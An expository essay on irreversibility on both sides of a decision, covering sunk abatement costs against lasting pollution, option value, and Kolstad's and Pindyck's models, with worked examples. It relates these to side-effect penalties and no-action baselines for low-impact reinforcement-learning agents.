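# When both acting and holding back are irreversible: sunk costs on two sides and the cost of inaction for low-impact AI agents

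## Two kinds of irreversible choice, and what a low-impact agent is

In economics, a decision is irreversible when undoing it later is impossible or too costly. Such decisions call for extra care when the people making them expect to learn more later, since they may learn it too late to use it. Environmental economists developed the theory in the 1970s to address the loss of wilderness. They later applied it to pollution, where it gave reasons both for and against caution. Artificial intelligence researchers face a related problem in training an agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) to do its job without lasting damage to its surroundings. They commonly subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes its environment or closes off options. They often measure that change against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

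A coal-burning power plant shows how both choices can be permanent. The government must decide whether to make the plant install a scrubber, a large and expensive device that cleans the exhaust. Nobody yet knows how harmful the pollutant is, and it stays in the air for decades. If the government orders the scrubber and the harm turns out to be slight, the money has gone into equipment nobody needs. If it waits and the harm turns out to be severe, no later order can remove what the plant has already emitted.

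The economist Robert Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes these as two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. Spending on the scrubber is a sunk cost, meaning nobody can recover it if the decision proves wrong. A utility that commits to paying extra for low-sulphur coal also has a sunk cost, spread over years. Pindyck uses the term "sunk benefit" for the lasting damage that early action avoids. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected benefits of a policy, subtracts the expected costs, and approves the policy if the result is positive. Pindyck argues that this method leaves out the value of waiting before paying a sunk cost, which biases it towards adopting the policy, and the sunk benefit, which biases it against. Both errors are larger the more uncertainty there is now and the faster it will be resolved.

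He considers each effect separately. Suppose first that the pollutant lingers but the control equipment is short-lived. If the harm turns out to be small, the government can relax its limits. If it turns out to be large, even very strict limits would take years to bring the concentration down. Only the second outcome leads to regret, so the best limit today is tighter than it would be for a pollutant that clears quickly. Now suppose that the air clears quickly but the equipment lasts for decades. If the harm turns out to be large, the government can tighten the rules and the problem goes away. If it turns out to be small, firms are stuck with machinery they did not need, so the best policy today requires less abatement. Kolstad (1996) had earlier studied the same tension between emitting too much and investing too much in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (harms from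 pollutants that accumulate). The power plant has both a lingering pollutant and long-lived equipment, so neither argument alone settles what to do.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. That definition is too broad to help with choosing, so it is more useful to ask how much a decision would cost to undo and how long that would take. A scrubber that the plant could resell for a third of its price is two-thirds sunk. *Quasi-option value*, the chapter on this subject in the OECD's manual of cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about forests. After farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest can still grow on the same land. It may look just like the old one, but its ecology will differ. On the cost side, the chapter mentions fishing fleets, a standard example of capital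 with only one use.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, discuss what happens to trout when sewage feeds nutrients into a lake. If the sewage stops early enough, the trout may return after many years, though perhaps in smaller numbers. If it stops later, another species may have replaced them, and the trout never recover even when the water is nearly as clean as before. Fisher and Hanemann therefore treat irreversible damage as an extreme case of slow recovery, in which recovery takes infinitely long, or at least longer than anyone is planning for.

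Irreversibility matters only when there is uncertainty. Pindyck imagines that we know exactly how people will value a wilderness in each of the next 200 years and what a ski resort on the site would earn. We could then choose the option with the larger total and never wish to change our minds, so it wouldn't matter that the choice was permanent.

### Option value and the result of 1974

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of chance as if it were certain. It concluded that being unable to undo a decision after learning more can change which decision is best today. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in a paper that year, without assuming any particular attitude to risk, and called this change the "irreversibility effect".

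Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument in its simplest form. There are two periods and one tract of land. In each period the owner either preserves the land (0) or develops it (1), and development in the first period locks in development in the second. Write $B_1$ for the first-period benefit, net of environmental costs, and $B_2$ for the second-period benefit, which depends on an unknown $\theta$. The owner learns $\theta$ at the start of the second period. Developing at once has the expected value

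$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

while preserving for now, and choosing again after the news, has the expected value

$$V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}].$$

An analyst who ignores the news replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages and picks the better average today (Fisher admits to having done this himself). For that analyst, preserving in the first period is worth only

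$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}.$$

The gap between $V(0)$ and $V^*(0)$ is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open while more is learned. Arrow and Fisher's own name for it was quasi-option value. It is never negative. Someone who chooses after hearing the news can always make the choice they would have made without it, so on average they do at least as well. (Formally, this is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum function.)

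An example with invented numbers shows how the chance to learn can change the decision. Suppose preservation is worth 5 in the first period and development 12. In the second period, development is worth 60 for certain, while the wilderness is equally likely to be worth 100 or 10, an average of 55. An analyst who ignores learning values preservation now at 5 + 60 = 65 and development now at 12 + 60 = 72, and so builds. An owner who waits to learn the wilderness's value will keep it if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth 10. The second period is then worth 80 on average, which brings the total for preservation now to 85. The option value is the 20 added to the analyst's 65, and it makes preservation now worth more than development now.

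A large enough reward can outweigh the argument for holding back. If first-period development had been worth more than 25 instead of 12, building at once would still have been right. The option value also disappears if no new information will arrive. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, list the conditions under which Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect: future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, learning is possible, and either the choice is all-or-nothing or the benefits are linear. Economists dispute how far it extends to choices of degree with nonlinear benefits, and several papers from 1980 onwards gave conditions under which it seems to fail. Narain and colleagues reply that some of those conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are probably of little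 practical importance. Fisher is defending his own theorem here, but readers can check the distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions for themselves. In the laboratory, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today.

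For the power plant, the important assumption is instead that only development is irreversible. In the two-period model, an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop or preserve it next year.

The algebra of option value does not require the irreversible choice to be development. Fisher shows that his expression for option value is formally the same as the one Avinash Dixit and Pindyck derived for a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment is sunk because the firm cannot disinvest, but the firm can usually delay it and wait for news about prices and costs. A scrubber is such an investment. If sunk cost were the only irreversibility, the formula that gives a landowner reason to leave the valley alone for another year would also give the government reason to let the plant pollute for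 another year.

In Fisher and Hanemann's model, an authority decides in each period whether to build a treatment plant for a polluted lake, and past some point failing to build does damage that is hard to reverse. They describe this as a sin of omission rather than commission. An authority that controls pollution now and learns that the lake was in no danger can let the pollution resume, whereas one that waits and learns the opposite may have no remedy. The value of flexibility is therefore a reason to act. In both this case and the landowner's, keeping options open is valuable when more information is expected, but this favors doing nothing for now only if doing nothing keeps the options open.

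### The low-impact agent

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, which is a full description of how things stand, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, assumes a "noop" action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

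A reward for a task usually covers the task and little else, which is the problem they address. In their first example, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on speed, the agent breaks the vase. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both agents do something irreversible by default, but the designer wants only the eggs broken, and would like to get this without listing in advance everything an agent should leave alone.

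A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, since the agent can go around it at the cost of a little time. But it would also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted one. So Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty, which puts a price on the disruption and lets a sufficiently valuable task pay it. At each step $t$ the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

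Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The function $d$ measures how far the resulting state deviates from the baseline, for instance by counting the options the agent has lost. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the deviation matters. An agent that learns from a reward of this form is a low-impact agent.

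Whether the scheme works depends on $\beta$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the short path is worth 10 and the detour 9, that the omelette is worth 50 and doing nothing 0, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 4. With $\beta = 1$ the agent walks around the vase, because 10 − 4 is less than 9, and makes the omelette, because 50 − 4 is more than 0. With $\beta$ below 0.25 it breaks the vase, and with $\beta$ above 12.5 it does nothing instead of making the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight by trial. For each penalty in each of their small test environments, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. Designers will seldom have such a score outside a test environment.

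The objective needs both the reward and the penalty, because an agent that has something to lose by acting and nothing to gain will do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) gives an example with a somewhat different kind of penalty, one for breaking checkable rules on the way to a goal. It trained policies on the penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, and every run ended in what it calls the "inaction trap", with no violations and no successes.

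Researchers still use the general form. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's utility as its outcome minus $\beta$ times its rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer may fix the reference action beforehand or take it from an existing policy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on an earlier penalty of this kind and replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline is often a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Designers have tried several other baselines, with quite different results.

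A penalty for lost options resembles the economists' option value, since both make an agent hesitate before doing something permanent. But Krakovna and colleagues cite none of the economists named above in their paper, and their penalty does not depend on any estimate of what the agent or its designer might learn by waiting. The comparison is therefore an analogy, and each conclusion drawn from it needs its own justification.

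A low-impact agent in charge of the power plant could install the scrubber, which is a large and costly change, or choose the noop, which leaves the exhaust as it was. But each hour of the noop adds to a stock of pollutant that nobody can remove. Arrow and Fisher's landowner did not face this problem, because a valley left alone for a year is still there afterward. What happens to a rule that favours holding back when holding back also closes options?

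## Kolstad's two-period problem: lasting pollution against wasted equipment

In Charles Kolstad's 1996 model, an authority decides twice how far to cut emissions of a pollutant. It makes the first decision without knowing how much harm the pollutant does, then learns more before the second. The first decision leaves behind pollutant that has not yet decayed and equipment for cutting emissions, such as scrubbers, that has not yet worn out. Kolstad studied how the prospect of learning should change the first decision. He kept this effect separate from risk aversion, because an authority that dislikes gambles may cut emissions even if it will never learn anything.

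Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, explain what Kolstad meant by irreversible in each case. Pollution is irreversible because emissions cannot be negative: the authority can stop adding pollutant but cannot take any out. Equipment is irreversible because it lasts, and while it lasts it keeps emissions below a certain level whether or not anyone still wants them there. Write $M_1$ for the stock of pollutant after the first period, $\delta_M$ for the fraction that decays before the second, and $E_2$ for second-period emissions. The stock then becomes

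$$M_2 = (1-\delta_M)M_1 + E_2, \qquad E_2 \ge 0.$$

Equipment follows the same pattern, with an initial stock $K_1$, a rate of wear $\delta_K$ and new investment $I_2$:

$$K_2 = (1-\delta_K)K_1 + I_2, \qquad I_2 \ge 0.$$

The irreversibility is in the two inequalities. Without them, the authority could correct either stock in full as soon as the news arrived.

### When irreversibility changes today's decision

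A constraint "binds" when it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise do. Say the stock of pollutant is 100 units and 10 will decay. If bad news makes the authority want a stock of 70, it cannot get below 90 and will wish it had emitted less. If even the worst possible news would leave it wanting 95, it can emit 5 more units and has nothing to regret. Similarly, an authority with 50 scrubbers, 5 of them about to wear out, has too many if good news leaves it wanting 20, but it can buy more if it wants 60.

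Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, show that this test is exact in a two-period model with two possible outcomes. Early action has an option value if and only if the authority might run into the limit on emissions, and waiting has one if and only if it might run into the limit on equipment. So if the authority would still want to emit a little more even after the worst news, a pollutant's permanence gives it no reason to hold back today beyond the ordinary expected harm.

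The two decay rates determine how much of the pollution and equipment from the first decision remains when the news comes. As Bretteville and Aaheim summarise Kolstad's result, learning does not affect the first decision if it is slow enough compared with both rates. If a pollutant clears in ten years, a scrubber lasts twenty and the news takes fifty, both the pollution and the equipment will be gone before the news comes. With faster learning, the two irreversibilities push the first decision in opposite directions. Which one has the stronger effect depends on the relative sizes of the two rates and on how much damage the authority expects.

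Bretteville and Aaheim also count the cost of adjusting after the first decision, which doesn't depend on constraints. The authority will probably guess wrong at first, whatever it does, and have to pay to correct the mistake. By their reasoning, it should act early if the option value of early action plus the expected cost of correcting too little abatement is greater than the option value of waiting plus the expected cost of correcting too much.

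### Bad news and good news

The limit on emissions can bind only if the damage proves severe, and the limit on equipment can bind only if the damage proves slight. The option value of acting early therefore depends on what happens after bad news (the bad-news principle), and the option value of waiting depends on what happens after good news (the good-news principle). "Good" and "bad" refer to the environment, so the discovery that a firm's exhaust was harmless counts as good news, even though it is bad for a firm that has just paid for a scrubber.

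The good-news principle can have odd results for policy. In *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, Dijkstra and van Soest (2003) studied the equipment problem alone. Firms can buy a cleaner technology that lasts two periods, and the government learns the true damage in the second. If the firms' sunk costs are similar enough, the best first-period pollution tax can fall, rather than rise, as expected damage rises. This is because firms also expect a higher tax in the second period, which makes the technology attractive now. Too many of them may buy it, and the money is wasted if the damage turns out to be low. A lower tax in the first period prevents some of that waste, and if too few firms buy at first, others can still buy later.

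### A worked example

The following invented example reduces Kolstad's problem to a single plant. The plant costs 4 and stops one unit of pollution in each of two periods. Each unit does damage of 6 or 0, with equal chance, and the authority learns which after the first period. The damage occurs at the end of the second period. By then some of the first unit has cleared harmlessly, leaving only a share $m$ of its damage. If the damage proves to be 0, the authority can sell the plant and recover a share $s$ of its cost. The authority is risk-neutral and wants the lowest expected cost.

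If the authority builds now, it pays 4 and gets back $4s$ half the time, so the expected cost is $4 - 2s$. If it waits, it lets the first unit out, which costs $3m$ on average. After bad news it then builds, because paying 4 to prevent damage of 6 is worthwhile. That happens half the time and adds 2, for a total of $3m + 2$. If it never builds, it lets out both units and the expected cost is $3m + 3$. Building now is therefore best when

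$$3m + 2s > 2.$$

We can see the two principles by comparing building now with waiting under each outcome. After bad news, an authority that waited is worse off by $6m$, the permanent damage it could have prevented. After good news, an authority that built is worse off by $4(1-s)$, the part of the price it cannot recover. Since the outcomes are equally likely, the authority should build now when $6m$ is greater than $4(1-s)$, the same condition as before.

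An authority that ignores learning would treat the decision as now or never. It would compare a cost of 4 with a cost of $3m + 3$ and build whenever $m$ exceeds one third. The correct threshold depends on how much of the plant's price is recoverable:

| Share of the plant's cost recoverable ($s$) | Build now if the permanent share ($m$) exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 |
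| 1 | 0 |

The now-or-never rule can be wrong in either direction. In one example, the plant has no resale value and half of the pollutant's damage is permanent. Building now costs 4, waiting costs 3.5 and never building costs 4.5. Under the rule, the authority would build, because 4 is less than 4.5, but waiting is cheaper. In a second example, the plant keeps three quarters of its value and only a quarter of the damage is permanent. Under the rule, the authority would not build, because building costs 4 and never building costs 3.75. But the authority may be able to sell the plant, which lowers the cost of building now to 2.5. Waiting costs 2.75, so the authority should build now.

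The now-or-never rule goes wrong because it leaves out two chances to revise the decision. The chance to build after bad news lowers the cost of not building today by 1, and the chance to sell after good news lowers the cost of building today by $2s$. When $s$ is one half, the two reductions are equal and the rule happens to give the right answer. The permanent share $m$ appears in both calculations because permanent damage is an expected cost even for someone who will never learn anything.

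The odds matter as well. If the chance of high damage is $p$ instead of one half, building now is better than waiting when

$$6pm > 4(1-p)(1-s).$$

For a plant with no resale value, a chance of three quarters lowers the threshold for $m$ from two thirds to two ninths. With a chance of one quarter, waiting is better even if all the damage is permanent.

The decision depends on how damage is distributed as well as on its average. Suppose each unit does damage of 12 with a chance of one quarter, and otherwise 0. The average is still 3, and the now-or-never rule still gives a threshold of one third. But the plant now goes to waste three times out of four, and if it has no resale value, no value of $m$ makes building now better than waiting. Waiting can be better despite the possible damage of 12 because the authority can still stop the second unit, and because the example assumes no aversion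 to risk. If each unit instead did damage of 7 or 5, the authority would want the plant whichever level it learned. The plant's sunk cost would then be irrelevant, and the authority should build at once if any of the first unit's damage is permanent.

### What the climate models found

Economists have quantified this problem mainly for greenhouse gases. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a second 1996 paper, Kolstad built an empirical model of the climate and the economy in which the damage from warming is uncertain and people learn about it over time. Pommeret and Prieur report that, in this model, uncertainty and irreversibility together justified weaker controls and higher emissions. Kolstad also found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may encourage flexibility. A firm that expects the tax to end has a reason to prefer measures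 it can drop.

In that model only the irreversibility of equipment affected the result. According to Bretteville and Aaheim, Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain later pointed out that this was because the limit on emissions never bound with the values Kolstad chose. It would bind only if the news were so bad that people wanted to stop all emissions at once and then remove some of the gas already in the air, and nothing in his range of possible damages was that bad. We can therefore learn little from his result about cases where the limit does bind. Bretteville and Aaheim also mention Brekke and Lystad (2000), who noticed that Kolstad's equipment never wore out and found that even a small rate of wear reversed his conclusion.

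A model can recommend higher emissions for reasons other than sunk equipment. The model in Ulph and Ulph's *Global warming, irreversibility and learning* (1997) has no abatement equipment. They gave a condition under which irreversibility lowers emissions with two periods, but it did not hold in their simulations of many periods, where emissions were higher with learning than without it. One explanation is that people who expect to know more later can plan to make deep cuts then, and only if they turn out to need them.

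Fisher and Narain did their own calculation in a 2002 working paper, *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, and in an article the following year. They defined sunk equipment as equipment that nobody can turn back into other goods, and they let the chance of a catastrophe rise with the amount of greenhouse gas. This gave pollution more weight than in Kolstad's model, but they still found that the sunk cost of equipment had the stronger effect. Bretteville and Aaheim attribute this result to the ten-year first period, during which the concentration of greenhouse gases does not change much. Torvanger (1997) used three periods and a similar assumption about risk, and found that the irreversibility of the climate had the stronger effect.

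The plant example shows why the length of the period matters so much. If the news comes after a tenth of the time, only a tenth of a unit escapes in the first period. With everything else unchanged, waiting then costs $0.3m + 2$. Even if all the damage is permanent, the authority should build now only if it can recover more than 85% of the plant's cost.

Four years before their working paper, Narain and Fisher had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), they simulated a society that divides a fixed income of 10 in each period between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement equipment, so more consumption means less abatement. They varied how reversible the equipment was and how fast the gas decayed. With learning and a fixed chance of catastrophe, making equipment harder to convert raised consumption in most periods,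 but never by as much as 1%. Making the gas decay more slowly lowered consumption by far more, and when they made both changes, consumption fell. When the chance of catastrophe depended on the amount of gas, the effect of sunk equipment disappeared.

This is weak evidence that lasting pollution matters more in the real world. Narain and Fisher give no empirical source for the values in their table of parameters. The table lists decay rates of 50% and 30% per period, so even the "irreversible" gas loses almost a third of its stock each period. Equipment is either fully or half convertible. The sizes of these changes in decay rate and convertibility are arbitrary, and making one of them larger could alter which effect looks stronger.

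In their simulations without learning, consumption also fell when the gas became more lasting, so learning cannot explain the whole fall. When the gas decays more slowly, each unit does harm for longer, and anyone would want to emit less of it. The plant example has the same feature, since $m$ raises the cost of waiting whether or not the authority expects any news. Isolating the value of flexibility would require comparing people who expect to learn with people who do not, at the same decay rate.

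In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, Narain and Fisher (1999) used mathematical derivation instead of simulation and again found that the accumulation of gas had the stronger effect on emissions. They left out learning because it would have made the mathematics unmanageable. Their paper therefore shows that lasting pollution can justify lower emissions even without learning, but not how much the prospect of learning adds.

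### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model treats as irreversible. Kolstad and the Ulphs required only that emissions could not be negative. The gas could still decay, so their limit bound only if people wanted the stock to fall faster than it would through decay alone. Narain and Fisher also required that the gas hardly decay, and they showed that this stricter definition strengthens the effect of lasting pollution. They also found that under Kolstad's definition, the limit never binds once the economy reaches a steady state, because emissions then just replace what decays. Before then, it can bind only if society starts with much more gas than it wants.

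Carbon dioxide does not fit either definition neatly. Bretteville and Aaheim note that it has no single lifetime, because different natural processes remove it at different rates. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), about 22% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. A model that applies one decay rate to the whole stock will therefore overstate how long some of the gas lasts and understate how long the rest does. Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so it is closer to the pollutant that clears while the scrubber is still running.

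Economists also disagree about how to model equipment. Kolstad treated it as sunk if it lasts a long time, and in his model it costs nothing to install. Narain and Fisher object that the real worry is being unable to put the resources spent on equipment to other use. A durable machine with a good resale market is not much of a sunk cost. Durability also reduces the need for new investment because old machines keep working, even when there is nothing to learn. Pommeret and Prieur object instead to Kolstad's assumption that installed equipment caps emissions, since a firm with a scrubber can still emit more by producing more.

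The critics have the better argument here. In the plant example, the resale share $s$ decides whether the authority regrets building, and the plant's lifespan matters only because it determines how much pollution the plant can stop. But the critics' definition does not always weaken the case for waiting. Fisher and Narain used it in their later calculation and still found that sunk equipment had the stronger effect.

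The price of abatement can also change the answer. Pommeret and Prieur included both irreversibilities in a continuous-time model. They found that when abatement is cheap, the best level of pollution is higher than it would be without any irreversibility, because the option to adopt a policy later is valuable. When abatement is expensive, that option is worth less, and the best level of pollution is lower. It was also lower in their calibrated version, contrary to most earlier work.

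All the models with learning assume that waiting brings useful knowledge, but Bretteville and Aaheim point out that research can also reveal new reasons for doubt. Between its 1995 and 2001 reports, the IPCC widened its range for future warming because scientists understood the underlying processes better. An authority that waits a decade for a clear answer may not get one, and the pollution from that decade will still be in the air.

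### When the polluting equipment is sunk too

So far, only the authority that acts has bought anything, but people who delay abatement usually keep investing in something else, often equipment that pollutes. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) studies this problem for power stations. It cites an estimate that investors were planning to spend almost 1 trillion US dollars on new fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal. If climate policy later becomes strict, the owners cannot convert those plants to another use.

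They first worked through a simple investment problem. An investor can put money into an asset that will earn less than other investments after a known date. If the investor could convert the asset at any time, it would make sense to keep buying until that date. Since conversion is impossible, the investor has to stop earlier. The existing assets then earn more than other investments for a while, which must make up for the lower returns that follow. Similarly, society should stop building coal plants sooner than it would if it could convert them, which lowers emissions in the short term.

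Baldwin and colleagues then put this into a model of the whole economy based on DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model. They added an energy sector with irreversible investment in polluting plants, and clean energy that becomes cheaper as more of it is built. They ran the model with Nordhaus's estimates of climate damage and also with a requirement that warming stay below 2°C. The irreversibility of polluting plants changed the timing of investment only when the climate target was strict enough. Irreversibility is a binding constraint only if society would otherwise dismantle some of its plants. Under a mild policy, the stock of coal plants can shrink fast enough as old ones wear out, but a strict policy requires it to shrink faster than that.

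Investors in this model know the future. The result is compatible with Pindyck's point that irreversibility does not matter without uncertainty, because the comparisons are different. His wilderness example compared two plans that were both possible, while Baldwin and colleagues compare the best possible plan with the one people would choose if they could convert the equipment. Those plans differ even without uncertainty. The result shows that delay can involve sunk costs of its own, but because the future is known, it is not an option value of the kind Arrow and Fisher described.

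The plant example can include this cost. Suppose that if the authority waits, the local utility spends 1 on machinery that will be useless if the authority later builds the control plant. If the authority builds immediately, the utility never buys the machinery. Waiting therefore wastes an extra 1 after bad news, or 0.5 on average, so it costs $3m + 2.5$. If the plant has no resale value, the authority should build immediately when more than half of the first unit's damage is permanent, down from two thirds before. The threshold falls because waiting now also commits money that may be wasted, although the pollutant is no more lasting and the plant is no easier to sell.

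## Pindyck's rule for when to act

In Kolstad's model and in the plant example, the authority could act on only two dates, and the news came between them. A real government can order a scrubber this year, next year or in twenty years, and it keeps learning about the harm. It therefore has to compare acting today with acting at every later date and with never acting. Pindyck derived a rule for this situation in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998; journal version 2000). The authority tracks how much harm each ton of the pollutant does and acts once that figure reaches a threshold.

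### The model

Let $M$ be the stock of pollutant in tons and $E$ the emissions in tons a year. Emissions add to the stock, and natural processes remove a fraction $\delta$ of it each year:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \beta E - \delta M.$$

Here $\beta$ is an absorption rate, the share of emissions that ends up in the stock. It equals 1 in Pindyck's examples. It is unrelated to the penalty weight of a low-impact agent, which is also written $\beta$.

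Each ton in the stock does harm worth $\theta$ dollars a year, so the total harm is $\theta M$ a year. The authority knows today's $\theta$ but not its future values, which follow

$$d\theta = \alpha\theta\,dt + \sigma\theta\,dz.$$

The symbol $\alpha$ is the average growth rate of the harm, $\sigma$ is its volatility, and $dz$ is a random shock. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the harm per ton typically moves up or down by about 20% in a year. This process is called geometric Brownian motion, and economists often use it to model share prices. Under it, the uncertainty never fully goes away, because the authority knows the current harm but is less sure of the harm further ahead. Pindyck thought this suited global warming, acid rain and the extinction of species, where he saw little evidence that the uncertainty would ever end.

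Until the authority acts, emissions stay at $E_0$. When it acts, emissions fall to zero permanently, and the authority pays a one-off, unrecoverable cost $K = kE_0$, where $k$ is the cost of ending one ton of annual emissions. The discount rate $r$ must be greater than $\alpha$; otherwise the present value of the future harm would be infinite.

### Where the threshold comes from

Start with one ton already in the stock. It does harm of $\theta$ a year, the ton shrinks at the rate $\delta$, and the harm per ton grows on average at the rate $\alpha$. Its present value is therefore $\theta/(r+\delta-\alpha)$. Emitting one ton a year forever costs this amount, times $\beta$, in every future year, and adding up those years means dividing by $r-\alpha$. For emissions of $E_0$ a year, the present value of the harm is

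$$V = \frac{\beta E_0\,\theta}{(r-\alpha)(r+\delta-\alpha)}.$$

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares $V$ with $K$ and acts if $V$ is larger.

Pindyck instead wrote down two value functions. Each gives the expected total of all future harm and spending, as a negative number, for an authority that decides well from now on. After the authority has acted, only the existing stock does harm:

$$W^A = -\frac{\theta M}{r+\delta-\alpha}.$$

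Before it acts, there is also the harm from continuing to emit, which the possibility of stopping makes less costly:

$$W^N = A\theta^{\gamma} - \frac{\theta M}{r+\delta-\alpha} - V.$$

The term $A\theta^{\gamma}$ is the option value, the value of being able to adopt the policy later. The option pays nothing until the authority uses it, so its value must grow on average at the discount rate. The average growth rate of $\theta^{\gamma}$ is $\alpha\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\gamma(\gamma-1)$, so $\gamma$ is the positive root of

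$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\gamma(\gamma-1) + \alpha\gamma - r = 0.$$

This root is always greater than 1 and falls toward 1 as volatility rises. The equation also has a negative root, but using it would make the option infinitely valuable when the pollutant is harmless.

The two functions have to join at the threshold $\theta^*$, which requires two conditions. Acting and waiting must be equally good there, so $W^N = W^A - K$. Their slopes must also match, because otherwise the authority could do better by moving the threshold slightly. The harm from the existing stock is the same in both functions and cancels. Writing $V^*$ for the value of $V$ at the threshold, and multiplying the slope condition by $\theta^*$, we get

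$$A(\theta^*)^{\gamma} = V^* - K, \qquad \gamma A(\theta^*)^{\gamma} = V^*.$$

Together these give $V^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}K$. The authority should wait until the harm it would prevent is worth more than the cost by the factor $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. In terms of the harm per ton, the rule is

$$\theta^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\cdot\frac{k\,(r-\alpha)(r+\delta-\alpha)}{\beta}.$$

The second fraction is the threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The size of the emissions cancels out because the costs and benefits are both proportional to it.

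### A worked example

In Pindyck's example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year and ending them costs 2 billion dollars, so $k$ is 6,667 dollars. The discount rate is 0.04, the decay rate is 0.02, the volatility is 0.2, and the harm has no average trend ($\alpha = 0$). Each ton now does 20 dollars of harm a year.

The equation for $\gamma$ becomes $0.02\,\gamma(\gamma-1) = 0.04$, which gives $\gamma = 2$ and a multiplier of 2. The ordinary threshold is 6,667 × 0.04 × 0.06, which is 16 dollars, and Pindyck's is twice that, 32 dollars. At the current 20 dollars, an ordinary analyst would act, but an authority following Pindyck's rule would wait.

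The analyst correctly calculates that ending emissions now would prevent 2.5 billion dollars of harm at a cost of 2 billion, a gain of 0.5 billion over never acting. But the calculation omits the option to act later, which is worth 0.78 billion and would be used up by acting now. When the harm per ton reaches 32 dollars, acting gains 2 billion, exactly what the option is then worth.

Since the harm has no average trend, the chance that it ever rises from 20 dollars to the 32 dollars at which the authority would act is 20/32, or 62.5%. Waiting is worthwhile because in the other 37.5% of cases the harm eventually dwindles towards nothing and the authority never spends the 2 billion.

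The whole multiplier in this example comes from uncertainty, but that is not true in general. If the harm grows by 1% a year with no uncertainty, the multiplier is $r/(r-\alpha)$, or 1.33, because an authority that can choose when to act does better to wait until the harm has grown.

The table shows how quickly the threshold rises with volatility. Pindyck calculated the thresholds with decay for volatilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other entries follow from his formula.

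| Volatility ($\sigma$) | Multiplier | Threshold, 2% decay a year | Threshold, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $16.0 | $10.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | $32.0 | $21.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | $59.7 | $39.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | $101.5 | $67.6 |
| 0.8 | 9.9 | $158.4 | $105.6 |

The threshold also rises with the discount rate. With a volatility of 0.2 and 2% decay, it is about 14 dollars at a discount rate of 2% and about 57 dollars at 6%. But Pindyck argues that economists spend too much time on the discount rate. For climate change, he put its plausible range at 2% to 5%, whereas the plausible range for volatility is much wider, and most studies implicitly set volatility to zero.

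### What permanent damage changes

If the pollutant never decays ($\delta = 0$), the ordinary threshold falls from 16 to 10.7 dollars and Pindyck's falls from 32 to 21.3. At 20 dollars the authority should still wait, though only just. Acting now would gain 1.750 billion dollars over never acting, and the option to act later is worth 1.758 billion.

The rule still favors waiting because $\delta$ does not appear in the equation for $\gamma$. The multiplier is therefore the same however long the pollutant lasts. Permanence lowers the threshold only by raising the present value of the harm from each ton, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts. Pommeret and Prieur make the same criticism, that the irreversibility of damage in Pindyck's model generates no option value.

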